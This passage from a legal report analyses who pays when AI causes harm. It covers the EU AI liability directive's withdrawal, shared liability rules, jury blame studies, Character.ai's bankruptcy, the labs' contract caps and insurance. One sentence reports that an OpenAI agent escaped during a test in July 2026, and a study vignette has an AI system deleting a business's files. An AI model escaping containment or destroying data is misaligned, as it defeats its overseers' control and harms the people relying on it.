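Work on the proposal stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act, according to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's history of the proposal. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee then commissioned a second impact assessment, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024), which was published that September. Hacker found that the Commission had considered too few options and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability.

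Hacker concluded that the EU still needed the law, but in a very different form. Inside Privacy's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* sets out his main changes:

- A regulation, which applies directly in every member state, would replace the directive and cover all software.
- The law would expressly cover discrimination and purely financial loss.
- The high-risk rules would extend to general-purpose AI.
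- To get evidence, a claimant would need to show only harm and the involvement of an AI system, and perhaps that a connection between them was not implausible.
- If a company breached the AI Act's rules on human oversight, the court would presume that the breach had led to the harmful output.
- Companies along the supply chain would share liability.

These changes would have done far more for the furniture maker than the original text, and easier access to evidence would have helped the job applicant.

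LexBlog reported that many governments doubted they needed the directive once the product liability rules existed. On 11 February 2025, twelve days after the Legal Affairs Committee's hearing on Hacker's study, the Commission put the proposal on its list of planned withdrawals, giving "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that the Commission promised to assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Frattone says this criticism may have influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

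Parliament had not yet settled its position. The member in charge of the file, Axel Voss of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), planned a draft report for June 2025 and a final vote for February 2026. In May 2025 the committee responsible for consumer protection called the directive premature and unnecessary. On 16 July the Commission decided to withdraw the directive, and the notice appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*. In December the Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

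### Was the proposal worth keeping?

The argument that the withdrawn directive overlapped with the product liability directive is strong for bodily injury. The patient with kidney failure is better off under the product liability directive, which requires no proof of fault and has its own presumptions. But the argument fails for the job applicant, the furniture maker and anyone else whose harm the product liability directive doesn't cover. The patient might also have used Article 3 of the withdrawn directive to get the software firm's logs before suing, if the symptom assistant counted as high-risk.

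Mindy Duffourc argues in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* that when an opaque medical AI system makes a mistake, it may be unclear whether anyone was at fault, and that the proposal did not define fault for such cases. A presumption about what a fault caused doesn't help a claimant who can't establish a fault. Duffourc expects national courts to adapt their own rules, and thinks this may work better than EU rules.

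Under the proposed directive, breaking the AI Act's rules or hiding evidence could have counted as fault. National courts can still use the AI Act as a standard of care, as Frattone points out, but the withdrawal left them without a common power to make companies disclose whether they had met it. Losing the disclosure rule was more serious than losing the rules on fault, because courts adapt the law only when people sue, and people without evidence may never sue.

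Both supporters and opponents of the directive could point to differences in national law. According to Stieffatre in *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*, Voss wanted to bring the 27 member states' liability laws closer together, but said he would consider dropping the text if it added no value. The proposal would have brought those laws only slightly closer, because it left each country to define fault and damage. The German and French versions of the furniture maker's case would still have ended differently.

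The case for simplification is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own figures. In 2022 it estimated that the directive would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market, mostly by reducing legal uncertainty. That estimate deserves some scepticism, given Hacker's criticism of the cost-benefit analysis. Frattone expected companies to gain less than victims, since companies would still have needed experts on each country's tort law.

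The withdrawal has probably not yet deprived anyone of a claim. Member states would have had two years to write the directive into national law, and it would have covered only damage that occurred after that. Even if Parliament had voted on schedule and governments had agreed at once, the directive could not have applied before 2028.

### The October 2026 split

On 22 October 2026, a European Parliament debate on global AI rules turned into an argument about the withdrawal, with the centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on opposite sides. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, argued that AI companies should be held liable just as a manufacturer is when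 its phone charger explodes.

Her comparison fits the product liability directive better than the withdrawn one, which would have required proof of fault. She had a stronger case for a liability act that covers testing and development. An agent that escapes during a test, as an OpenAI model did in July 2026, may never have reached the market, and a hacked company can't claim under the product liability directive in any case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

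Arba Kokalari of the EPP answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook and that the Greens and Socialists were living on "a completely different planet". Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but that national governments were very reluctant (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). He added that the AI Act and the product liability directive cover certain aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already objected in an interview that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims. The Commission made the same point in 2022, writing that safety rules "do not provide individual relief" to people who have suffered damage.

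The EPP is divided. Kokalari wants less regulation, but Voss, a party colleague, called in the same debate for international inspections of AI companies, mandatory testing and liability requirements. He and Benifei had earlier asked the Commission to include an updated directive in its package of simplified digital rules (Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*).

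The liberal Renew group opposed the directive in committee in 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, but it has since shown more interest in AI liability. On 10 November 2026 it invited Megan Garcia, who had sued Character Technologies and Google over her son's death, to speak at a seminar in the European Parliament. In *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), the group recalled the Commission's promise to assess whether the EU needs a new proposal, and said the assessment should examine how easily families can get redress when a child suffers harm.

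## When several companies are responsible, who pays, and what if one cannot?

Suppose the patient in the symptom-assistant case has kept the evidence and won. A court holds all three companies responsible for the 600,000-euro loss and assigns 20% of the fault to the lab, 50% to the software firm and 30% to the clinics. By then the software firm is bankrupt and can pay nothing. The patient may get the full 600,000 euros or only half of it, depending on how the law divides a loss among several wrongdoers.

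### Three ways to divide the loss

Joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the whole sum from any one of the liable companies. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares through a right of recourse, which American lawyers call contribution. Under several-only liability, each company owes only its own share, and the injured person has to collect from each of them. Hybrid rules may make a company jointly liable only above a certain share of the fault, or only for certain kinds of loss. They may also start with separate shares and redistribute any share that cannot be collected.

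Under several-only liability, the lab pays the patient 120,000 euros and the clinics pay 180,000. The patient gets 300,000 in total and bears the loss of the software firm's unpaid half.

Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand all 600,000 from the lab. The lab recovers 180,000 from the clinics and bears the remaining 420,000, three and a half times its own share. Many legal systems instead split the bankrupt company's share among the others in proportion to their fault. The lab's share is 20 percent and the clinics' is 30 percent, so the lab covers two fifths of the bankrupt company's 300,000 and the clinics cover three fifths. The lab then recovers 360,000 from the clinics and bears 240,000.

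| Rule | Patient receives | Lab bears | Clinics bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several only | 300,000 | 120,000 | 180,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share stays with the lab | 600,000 | 420,000 | 180,000 |
| Joint and several, missing share split in proportion | 600,000 | 240,000 | 360,000 |

According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), proportional splits are much more common than equal ones in American law. Germany's civil code also makes the solvent parties share what an insolvent one cannot pay.

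An injured person who was partly at fault may also have to absorb part of the share of a company that cannot pay. Suppose a patient's loss is 600,000 euros and the software firm is insolvent. The court finds the patient 10% at fault for ignoring a warning, and scales the other shares down to 18% for the lab, 45% for the software firm and 27% for the clinics. Under plain joint and several liability, the patient gets 540,000 euros. If the patient has to absorb a proportional part of the software firm's share, as a California appeal court required of a driver in 1983, the patient gets about 491,000 euros.

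### Where each rule applies

Article 12(1) of the EU's new product liability directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage under the directive jointly and severally liable. Here, that means the software firm and, if its model was defective, the lab. The clinics are liable under national fault law instead, which often leads to the same result. In Germany, for example, people responsible for the same harm are jointly liable for it. If every liable company is insolvent, the directive allows member states to pay the injured person from a compensation scheme, preferably one without public money, but doesn't require them to have one.

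American states differ widely. The table shows what the patient could collect on a negligence claim if the software firm is bankrupt and the patient is not at fault.

| Place | Rule | Patient collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Joint and several | 600,000 |
| California | Joint for economic losses such as medical bills and lost pay, several for pain and suffering | 600,000 |
| Pennsylvania | Joint only for a defendant with at least 60% of the fault | 300,000 |
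| Florida | Several only, with few exceptions | 300,000 |

Maryland is much harsher about the patient's own conduct, because a claimant with any fault normally gets nothing for negligence. Pennsylvania's 60% threshold helps the patient only when the company with most of the fault can pay. A lab that supplies a general-purpose model to a careless app maker will seldom have that much of the fault, so threshold rules mostly protect labs. Oregon redistributes shares that nobody can collect, but it exempts parties with 25% of the fault or less, so the lab would pay nothing extra there either.

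Under joint and several liability, a lab with 1% of the fault may owe the patient the full damages, but a lab with no fault owes nothing. Its lawyers will therefore fight harder over whether the base model was defective at all than over the lab's share of the fault.

Nobody has a formula for each company's percentage of fault. Counterfactual tests can measure how much the fine-tuning added to the error, but not how careless the software firm was. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes tracing the deliberate choices at each layer of an AI system, from the training objective to the deployer's instructions and the user's prompt. Each party's responsibility would depend on how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. But the paper lists "who owes what share when many hands build one system" as a remaining gap. Colorado's 2026 law replacing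 its AI Act tells courts to divide responsibility between developers and deployers by relative fault in certain discrimination cases, but leaves courts to decide how to weigh that fault. The law would cover the job applicant whom a biased tool rejected.

### Where jurors put the blame

In American trials, the jury usually decides what percentage of the fault each party bears. Jurors may blame the AI itself, which cannot be a defendant and has no money. Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign that blame when they learn they cannot assign it to the AI.

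They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four short stories. In one, scammers clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and fool her husband with a fake kidnapping. In another, a man gives an AI-written weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems, who comes to harm. The other two concern a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deletes a business's files. The participants worked through three rounds:

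1. They divided the fault between the injured person, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself.
2. They learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how the law turns percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay.

In the first round, 69 of 190 participants (36%) blamed the AI in at least one story, giving 97 sets of answers with some blame on the AI. In the second round, at least part of that blame went to someone other than the deployer in 71 of the 97 (73%): the user in 31, the injured person in 23, and both in 17. Participants therefore often did not treat the deployer like an employer who answers for an employee.

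Some of this is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. Even after allowing for that, the researchers found that blame moved to the user or the injured person in 26 of 95 answers (27%). One participant had put 10% on the injured person, 40% on the deployer, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. Without the AI, that participant put 25% on the injured person, 30% on the deployer and 45% on the user. The deployer's share fell even though it was now also responsible for its AI.

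Blame that shifts to the injured person directly reduces the award, and in a several-only state, blame that shifts to a private user often reduces what the injured person collects, because few users can pay a large judgment. In the weight-loss story, the one closest to the symptom assistant, participants put an average of 64% of the fault on the friend who fell ill. The researchers wrote the story to suggest about 50% and gave the deployer no part in causing the harm, so a patient with good evidence against the companies should do better. But many states refuse any compensation to a claimant with half or more of the fault. California's AB 316 would not prevent these shifts in blame, because it stops companies from arguing that the AI acted on its own but doesn't stop jurors from thinking so.

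The study also tested a standard worry about joint and several liability, that jurors will invent a little fault for a rich company so that it has to pay everything. It found little sign of this. Learning the rule raised the proportion of answers that gave the deployer any fault by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 6.4-point fall to a 7.5-point rise. The study tested three other rules with similar thresholds. After participants learned one of the four rules, 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Most of those who explained a crossing gave new arguments about the facts, and none mentioned the rule. One of them raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the figure that triggered full liability.

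This result is weaker than the finding about blame. The margin of error is wide enough to include an effect that would matter in court, and the participants decided alone after reading a paragraph. They also didn't know who could pay, whereas a real juror may well know that the lab is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that states that have abandoned joint and several liability make a narrow exception for cases where two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause harm that cannot be divided between them. They point out that Nevada and Oregon already keep joint and several liability for toxic spills. The researchers acknowledge that the exception would not help the injured person when blame shifts to that person. It would also expose careless private users to liability for the full damages.

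A bigger problem for the patient is that the proposal covers deployers and users, and a lab that only supplies a model may be neither. The experiment had no separate lab, because the researchers assumed that a lab and a deployer would settle their shares by contract. A contract can divide the loss between two companies that can pay, but it can't make a bankrupt deployer pay the patient.

### A defendant with more claims than money

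Character Technologies, which Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported debts of more than $50 million. The company was still losing $8–9 million a month in August, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which summarizes the filings and press reports about them.

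A new company called Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's app, brand and AI models at an auction in December. Its bid was worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the seller's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology, so the two deals should bring in a little under $45 million in cash. The court is due to consider them on 7 and 8 December.

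If a responsible company goes bankrupt, injured people are among the last creditors to be paid. The bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits against the company, and claimants have to file their claims with the bankruptcy court by a deadline. Lenders with collateral are paid first, then the costs of the bankruptcy itself, then certain debts such as recent wages and taxes. Injured people share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, in proportion to what each is owed. Any liability insurance the company has may add to what injured people receive.

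As of mid-October, the filings Bot Mutiny had reviewed did not address how the company would treat the lawsuits. In a hypothetical case where $20 million remains for ordinary creditors whose claims total $100 million, each would get 20 cents for every dollar claimed.

The buyer will not make up the difference. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a sale free and clear of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. A family harmed before the sale therefore can't normally sue the new owner, even though the app will keep running. States have some influence over the sale. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that forty-two attorneys general moved to block it over the privacy of children's chats. The company says the accounts and data of under-18s will not go to the buyer.

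If one company goes bankrupt, a claimant's best hope of being paid is probably a co-defendant, because bankruptcy courts usually let suits against other parties continue. Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, and Google could pay any plausible judgment. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the Kentucky Attorney General also sued the company's two founders personally.

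When one responsible company is bankrupt, the rule on shared liability affects how much the victim can collect. Suppose a Florida jury awards a family $10 million and puts 80% of the fault on Character Technologies and 20% on Google. Google would owe only its share, $2 million. If Character Technologies were bankrupt and paid 20 cents on the dollar, the family would get another $1.6 million, for a total of $3.6 million. Under joint and several liability, the family could collect the whole $10 million from Google.

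More recent victims may not have a second defendant like Google to claim against. The company sued alongside Google has since stopped developing its own models and begun adapting open-weight ones to save money. Someone harmed by the newer version who wanted a second defendant would have to sue the lab that published the weights, which may have had no dealings with the company.

### Does a rich co-defendant make smaller firms careless?

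The lab will object that joint and several liability makes it pay for other people's carelessness, and the rule may also encourage that carelessness. Suppose the software firm is still in business and has 50,000 euros. Under several-only liability, the patient has to pursue the firm for its half of the loss, because nobody else owes that money. Under joint and several liability, the patient can recover everything from the lab, and the lab's lawyers may decide that 50,000 euros isn't worth suing the firm for. A firm that expects this has less reason to pay for tests on drug interactions.

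The EU has accepted some of this risk to help small software makers. Under Article 12(2) of the directive, a company that builds a small firm's software into its own product can waive its right of recourse by contract, so the small firm owes it nothing if the software is defective. The symptom-assistant firm could use this rule if a larger company built its software into a medical device. The rule doesn't protect the firm from the lab, because the lab supplied a component to the firm.

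The objection is weaker for firms with almost no money. A firm with 50,000 euros can't lose more than that under either rule, so several-only liability won't make it careful about a 300,000-euro loss. Joint and several liability also gives the lab a reason to supervise its customers, because it may have to pay for their mistakes. The lab can ask for test results, refuse to supply health apps that have none, or insist that customers carry insurance, which some lawmakers would rather require by law. Under several-only liability, the patient bears any share a customer doesn't pay, so the lab has little reason to do any of this.

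Many American states have restricted joint and several liability since the 1980s, at different times, so economists can compare accident rates before and after. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental death rates fell when states restricted the rule. They consider this consistent with people taking more care when they can no longer rely on a co-defendant to pay. Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, had found a similar pattern in American birth records from 1989 to 2001, with fewer complications of labour and fewer caesarean sections after states reformed the "deep pockets rule" (joint and several liability). Caps on compensation for pain and suffering had the opposite effect.

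The evidence from other studies of the same period is less clear. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no link between bad birth outcomes and either tort reforms or the price of doctors' liability insurance. Rubin and Shepherd (2007) estimated that reforms between 1981 and 2000 were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, but joint and several liability is not among the reforms they singled out. They also associated caps on damages for pain and suffering with fewer deaths, while Currie and MacLeod found that such caps made births riskier. These two studies measured different outcomes, so both may be right, but their results make it hard to predict what a reform will do in a new industry.

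These comparisons are between states that chose to change their laws, often several at once, so other changes in those states may explain part of the results. Still, the evidence on accidental deaths favours the objection, so anyone defending joint and several liability for AI has to explain why AI would be different.

In Carvell and colleagues' model, the effect of joint and several liability depends on whether anyone can observe how careful each party is and on how the parties' actions combine to cause the harm. A lab that runs a fine-tuned model on its own computers can test it for dangerous answers before it goes on sale. A hospital seldom has that much control over a surgeon, or a client over a builder. A lab that has published its weights may not even know that the software firm exists. The case for joint and several liability is therefore much stronger for models that labs supply through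 an API than for open-weight models.

### When nobody can tell whose model it was

Under joint and several liability, the patient must still prove that at least one company is responsible. Sometimes the patient knows that one of several labs supplied the answer but can't find out which. For example, the software firm might send each question to whichever of three labs is cheapest at that moment, keep no record of its choices, and then go bankrupt.

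The closest precedent concerns DES, a synthetic hormone that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women between the 1940s and 1971 to prevent miscarriage. Some of their daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and Judith Sindell could not find out which one had made the pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made those pills. The court later decided that this liability is several only, meaning that each company owes just its own share, so a claimant who sues companies with 70% of the market collects at most 70% of the loss. In 1992 the Dutch Supreme Court went further and let DES claimants collect the whole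 loss from any one maker.

Most American courts have refused to extend market-share liability to products that differ in how dangerous they are, and New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns. Language models differ in this way too, and sales figures are weak evidence of which one likely failed.

An expert could make a better estimate by testing the models. Suppose the app sent 50% of its questions to lab A, 30% to lab B and 20% to lab C, and that their models approve the two medicines 1%, 2% and 4% of the time. Multiplying each lab's share of the questions by its failure rate gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.9. The chance that the wrong answer came from lab A is 0.5 / 1.9, or about 26%, compared with 32% for lab B and 42% for lab C.

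| Lab | Share of questions | Failure rate | Pays by market share | Pays by likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1% | 300,000 | 158,000 |
| B | 30% | 2% | 180,000 | 189,000 |
| C | 20% | 4% | 120,000 | 253,000 |

Under the ordinary American standard of proof, the patient would get nothing from any lab, because no lab is more likely than not to be the source. A court that accepted the figures in the last column would order the labs to compensate the patient, and the lab with the most dangerous model would pay the most. No court is known to have done this for AI.

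The labs may still have the missing evidence, because each can search its logs for the patient's exact words until it deletes the logs. Under the California rule, a lab that kept its logs could use them to prove that it never received the question and pay nothing, which gives every lab a reason to keep them. New York's version of market-share liability removes that reason, because a DES maker there must pay its share even if it can prove that another company made the pills.

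## Can the lab pass the cost to its customers by contract?

If the patient collects all 600,000 euros from the software firm, the firm has a right of recourse against the lab and the clinics. How much it gets back from the lab may depend on the standard terms it accepted when it opened its API account. Those terms can't reduce what either company owes the patient, because a contract binds only the parties to it and the patient isn't one.

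### What the labs' terms contain

A supplier can limit its exposure in three main ways. It can cap its liability at a fixed sum, disclaim any warranty (a promise about quality), and require the customer to indemnify it, which means covering the supplier's losses from other people's claims.

The table compares the standard terms of three labs. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have applied since June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a website that automatically tracks such documents. The table uses the May 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement. ConductAtlas has captured a newer version, dated 1 January 2026, with the same cap. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add rules for particular uses. Gemini API customers accept both Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and Google's older general API terms.

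| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 17 June 2025 | Agreement: 1 May 2025; service terms: 13 November 2026 | Gemini terms: 23 March 2026; general terms: 9 November 2021 |
| Cap on the lab's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | 6 months' payments |
| Warranty of quality | None | The service will match its documentation | None |
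| Lab indemnifies the customer for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Nothing in these terms |
| Customer indemnifies the lab for | Claims over its data or over banned uses | Claims related to its applications or content, or to use in breach of the agreement | Claims over misuse, breach of the terms, or data used with the API |
| Medical and other high-risk uses | Customer decides whether humans should review answers, and must warn users to check facts | "Not intended" for diagnosis or treatment; customer must check accuracy | Bans medical advice, clinical practice and uses where failure could cause death or injury |

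The indemnities labs give their customers cover disputes such as copyright claims, so the software firm could not use them for a patient's kidney failure. The indemnities customers give the labs cover much more, and at Anthropic and OpenAI the cap does not apply to them. OpenAI's is the widest of the three, and the patient's claim is plainly "related to" the firm's application, even if the base model made the mistake. Anthropic's is narrower and does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

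A lab can also shift costs to its customers by banning a use. A firm that sold a symptom assistant built on the Gemini API would breach Google's terms and owe Google an indemnity for the claims that followed. OpenAI does not ban medical uses outright. It sells a version of ChatGPT to health-care organisations, whose staff must not rely mainly on its answers when making decisions about a patient.

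Terms also depend on how the customer reaches the model. Google Cloud offers an additional indemnity for Gemini models used through its cloud platform. For customers in Mexico, Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* set the cap at 12 months' fees, twice the period in Google's general API terms. In October 2026, Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk uses and its customer indemnity to AI agents, according to ConductAtlas.

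### How typical these terms are

Liability caps are common in software contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* reports figures from the contract-rating company TermScout showing that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally. Only 38% of the AI vendors also cap what the customer may owe. AI vendors also offer fewer warranties, with 17% of their contracts promising that the product will match its documentation, compared with 42% of the others. These percentages are a rough guide, because Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts and "AI vendors" covers many companies besides the labs.

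The largest study concerns the terms that users accept, which matter to the patient directly. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined 86 widely available tools, all of which had terms. A substantial majority of the terms rule out negligence claims against the provider, most cap damages strictly, and nearly all require the user to indemnify the provider. They are milder in one respect, as 51% require arbitration (a private decision instead of a court case), compared with 66% in an earlier study of online terms in other industries. But 96% of the documents let the provider change the terms without the user's consent, according to Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* (2026).

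Smaller studies found much the same. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examined the terms that six services present to consumers in the EU. All six disclaim any assurance of quality, even to paying customers. Among coding tools, *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that Replit, Cursor and JetBrains all require users to indemnify them, and that JetBrains' indemnity covers claims over what its AI writes. Providers in an early sample from 2023 already presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines, according to *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2024), although the providers' own models write the answers.

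The patient probably accepted terms like these when opening the symptom assistant. In the United States, those terms could seriously weaken the claim. Courts have long refused to let makers of physical goods disclaim liability for injuries to consumers, and the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states have adopted for sales of goods, presumes that limits on damages for such injuries are unfair. It is less certain whether these protections cover an app. Courts are more likely to enforce an arbitration clause, which would deny the patient a jury trial. The terms might also protect the firm's "suppliers", in which case the patient would have unknowingly agreed to protect a lab not named anywhere in the app.

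### What the software firm can recover

Suppose the software firm can pay this time, and has paid the patient 600,000 euros. It spends 40,000 euros a year on the lab's API, and the lab's terms cap liability at one year's fees.

How much the cap costs the firm depends on how a court divides the fault. Under the earlier division of 20% for the lab, 50% for the firm and 30% for the clinics, the firm can recover 180,000 euros from the clinics under any of these terms. The last two columns show the result if a court instead finds that the lab's base model caused the whole loss and that neither the firm nor the clinics were at fault.

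| Lab's terms | Lab 20% at fault: firm recovers from lab | Firm bears | Lab wholly at fault: firm recovers from lab | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 120,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Cap of 12 months' fees | 40,000 | 380,000 | 40,000 | 560,000 |
| Cap of 6 months' fees | 20,000 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 580,000 |
| Customer's indemnity covers the claim | 0 | 420,000 | 0 | 600,000 |

The cap costs the firm 80,000 euros when fault is shared across the chain, and 560,000 euros, or 14 years of API fees, when the lab is wholly to blame.

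The lab might try to pay less than the cap. Anthropic's terms exclude "consequential" and "indirect" damages, and a lab could argue that money the firm paid to a patient is an indirect loss. The firm would answer that compensating patients is the most direct loss a faulty health model can cause.

The firm also has some arguments against the cap. Its right of recourse comes from the general law on shared liability, not from the contract. OpenAI's cap applies to liability "under the agreement" and Google's to claims "under the terms", so the firm could argue that neither covers a recourse claim. Anthropic's wording leaves little room for this argument because it covers any damages related to the terms, whether in contract, tort or strict product liability. OpenAI's cap also does not apply to gross negligence. That exception might apply if the firm could show that the lab's own tests had revealed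 the dangerous answer and the lab had released the model anyway.

The indemnity row is the harshest for the firm, but courts may limit the indemnity's effect. Many American courts won't read an indemnity as covering the protected company's own negligence unless the clause makes that clear. In a state with several-only liability, such as Florida, the firm would never have paid the lab's share of the damages, so the cap would hardly matter. But the lab could still use an indemnity to recover its own share from the firm.

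An indemnity protects the lab only up to the amount the customer can pay. If the patient sues the lab instead and collects the 600,000 euros, a firm with 50,000 euros can reimburse the lab for at most that amount, however broad its promise. Contracts therefore protect a lab that sells to thousands of small companies much more reliably against its customers' recourse claims than against claims by injured strangers.

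### What EU law allows companies to agree

The EU's new product liability directive deals with these contracts in three articles. Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. Even if the patient ticked a box accepting every clause that Newman and Sawicki describe, a court would have to ignore any limit on a claim under the directive. The article doesn't apply to losses outside the directive's scope, such as purely financial loss.

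Article 14 grants the right of recourse "in accordance with national law", so each country decides whether a cap can reduce it.

Some countries restrict such clauses even between businesses. German courts apply a fairness test to standard terms, and they rarely let a supplier limit its liability for gross negligence or for breach of its most basic obligations. French law disregards a clause that deprives a contract's essential obligation of its substance. But the lab can choose which law governs the contract. Under Anthropic's terms for European customers, Irish law applies and a single arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes, so a German software firm would struggle to rely on the German test.

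Article 12(2) expressly allows one kind of agreement, the waiver of recourse against a micro or small maker of software components. Frontier labs are far too large to qualify. In EU law a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros, and its owners and partner companies count towards both limits.

The software firm could try to use this rule against the lab by arguing that lawmakers allowed waivers for small suppliers because they meant to forbid them for large ones. It would argue that a cap removing 560,000 euros of a 600,000-euro claim is effectively a waiver. The directive also forbids national rules that diverge from it, so the firm could argue that no country may allow a waiver that Article 12(2) rules out.

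The lab has the better argument. Article 12(2) guarantees that a small supplier's waiver will hold throughout the EU, whatever national law says, but it prohibits nothing, and Articles 12(1) and 14 both leave recourse to national law. The directive's preamble also notes that some member states already used such agreements, and it justifies them because the manufacturer of the whole product remains liable to the injured person. That reasoning applies to a large supplier too. Whether a large lab's cap is enforceable therefore probably depends on the law that governs the contract, not on the directive. The rules are so new that no court has decided the question. Meanwhile, law firms such as Reed Smith are advising companies to revise their supply contracts and indemnities.

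### Should the customer carry the risk?

In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball argues that companies that deal with each other are best placed to divide foreseeable risks between them by contract. An AI company might share much less risk with a hospital than with a florist, and charge accordingly. This argument partly fits the case of the symptom assistant. The software firm knew that patients would ask about medicines, and it could have added a check against a list of dangerous combinations. The lab received 40,000 euros a year for a general service. If it had to insure every customer's use without limit, it would raise its prices or refuse health companies.

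The standard terms don't price by risk as Ball describes, though. A florist and a health company that each pay 40,000 euros a year get the same cap, regardless of how dangerous their use is, because the cap depends on the size of the bill. Google's ban on medical advice comes closer, but it leaves a health company with no terms at all.

Small customers also have little chance to bargain. Texas Bar Practice's *Contract Considerations for AI Vendors* (2025) notes that even lawyers often assume these agreements are not negotiable. It urges them to try, and advises those who can't negotiate to weigh how much risk they can tolerate. A 30-person firm can choose another lab, but it will find a similar cap there. Ball concedes that consumers have little or no power to negotiate software terms, and imagines AI systems negotiating a separate contract for each use, within limits that lawmakers set.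 That might help a small firm that can't afford a lawyer, but the firm would still have no better option if every lab refused to raise its cap.

The labs' copyright indemnities weaken the claim that they cannot accept open-ended risk. Anthropic and OpenAI already promise uncapped cover to customers against certain intellectual property claims. This is reasonable because the lab chose the training data and the customer can't inspect it. By the same logic, the lab should bear the cost of errors already in the base model, and the customer should bear the cost of errors introduced by its own fine-tuning and app design. The counterfactual test described earlier could separate the two in many cases. Capping the lab's liability only for the customer's errors would still let the lab sell a cheap general service and give it a reason to fix its own errors.

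Ball would go further and give AI companies that join a contract-based system a shield against tort claims. A reader replied beneath the essay that this misses the central question of what a careless developer owes an injured person who has no contract with it. Ball does suggest the contracts could include compensation for bystanders. But the patient would then depend on a clause that two companies had negotiated without them, and in the EU, Article 15 would prevent such a clause from replacing a claim under the directive.

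## Can insurance and industry pools guarantee that there is money to pay?

If a software firm has only 50,000 euros, the patient can't collect more than that from it, whatever a court orders. Liability insurance can raise that amount. The firm pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays for the firm's legal defence and the compensation it owes, up to an agreed limit. A policy with a limit of 1 million euros would normally cover the patient's whole 600,000 euros, even if the firm had since gone bankrupt.

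A patient may still get nothing because many business policies pay only for claims that arrive while the policy is running. If the firm closes in 2028 and stops paying premiums, its insurance may not pay a patient who sues in 2029, even though the firm was insured on the day of the injury.

### What an insurer needs

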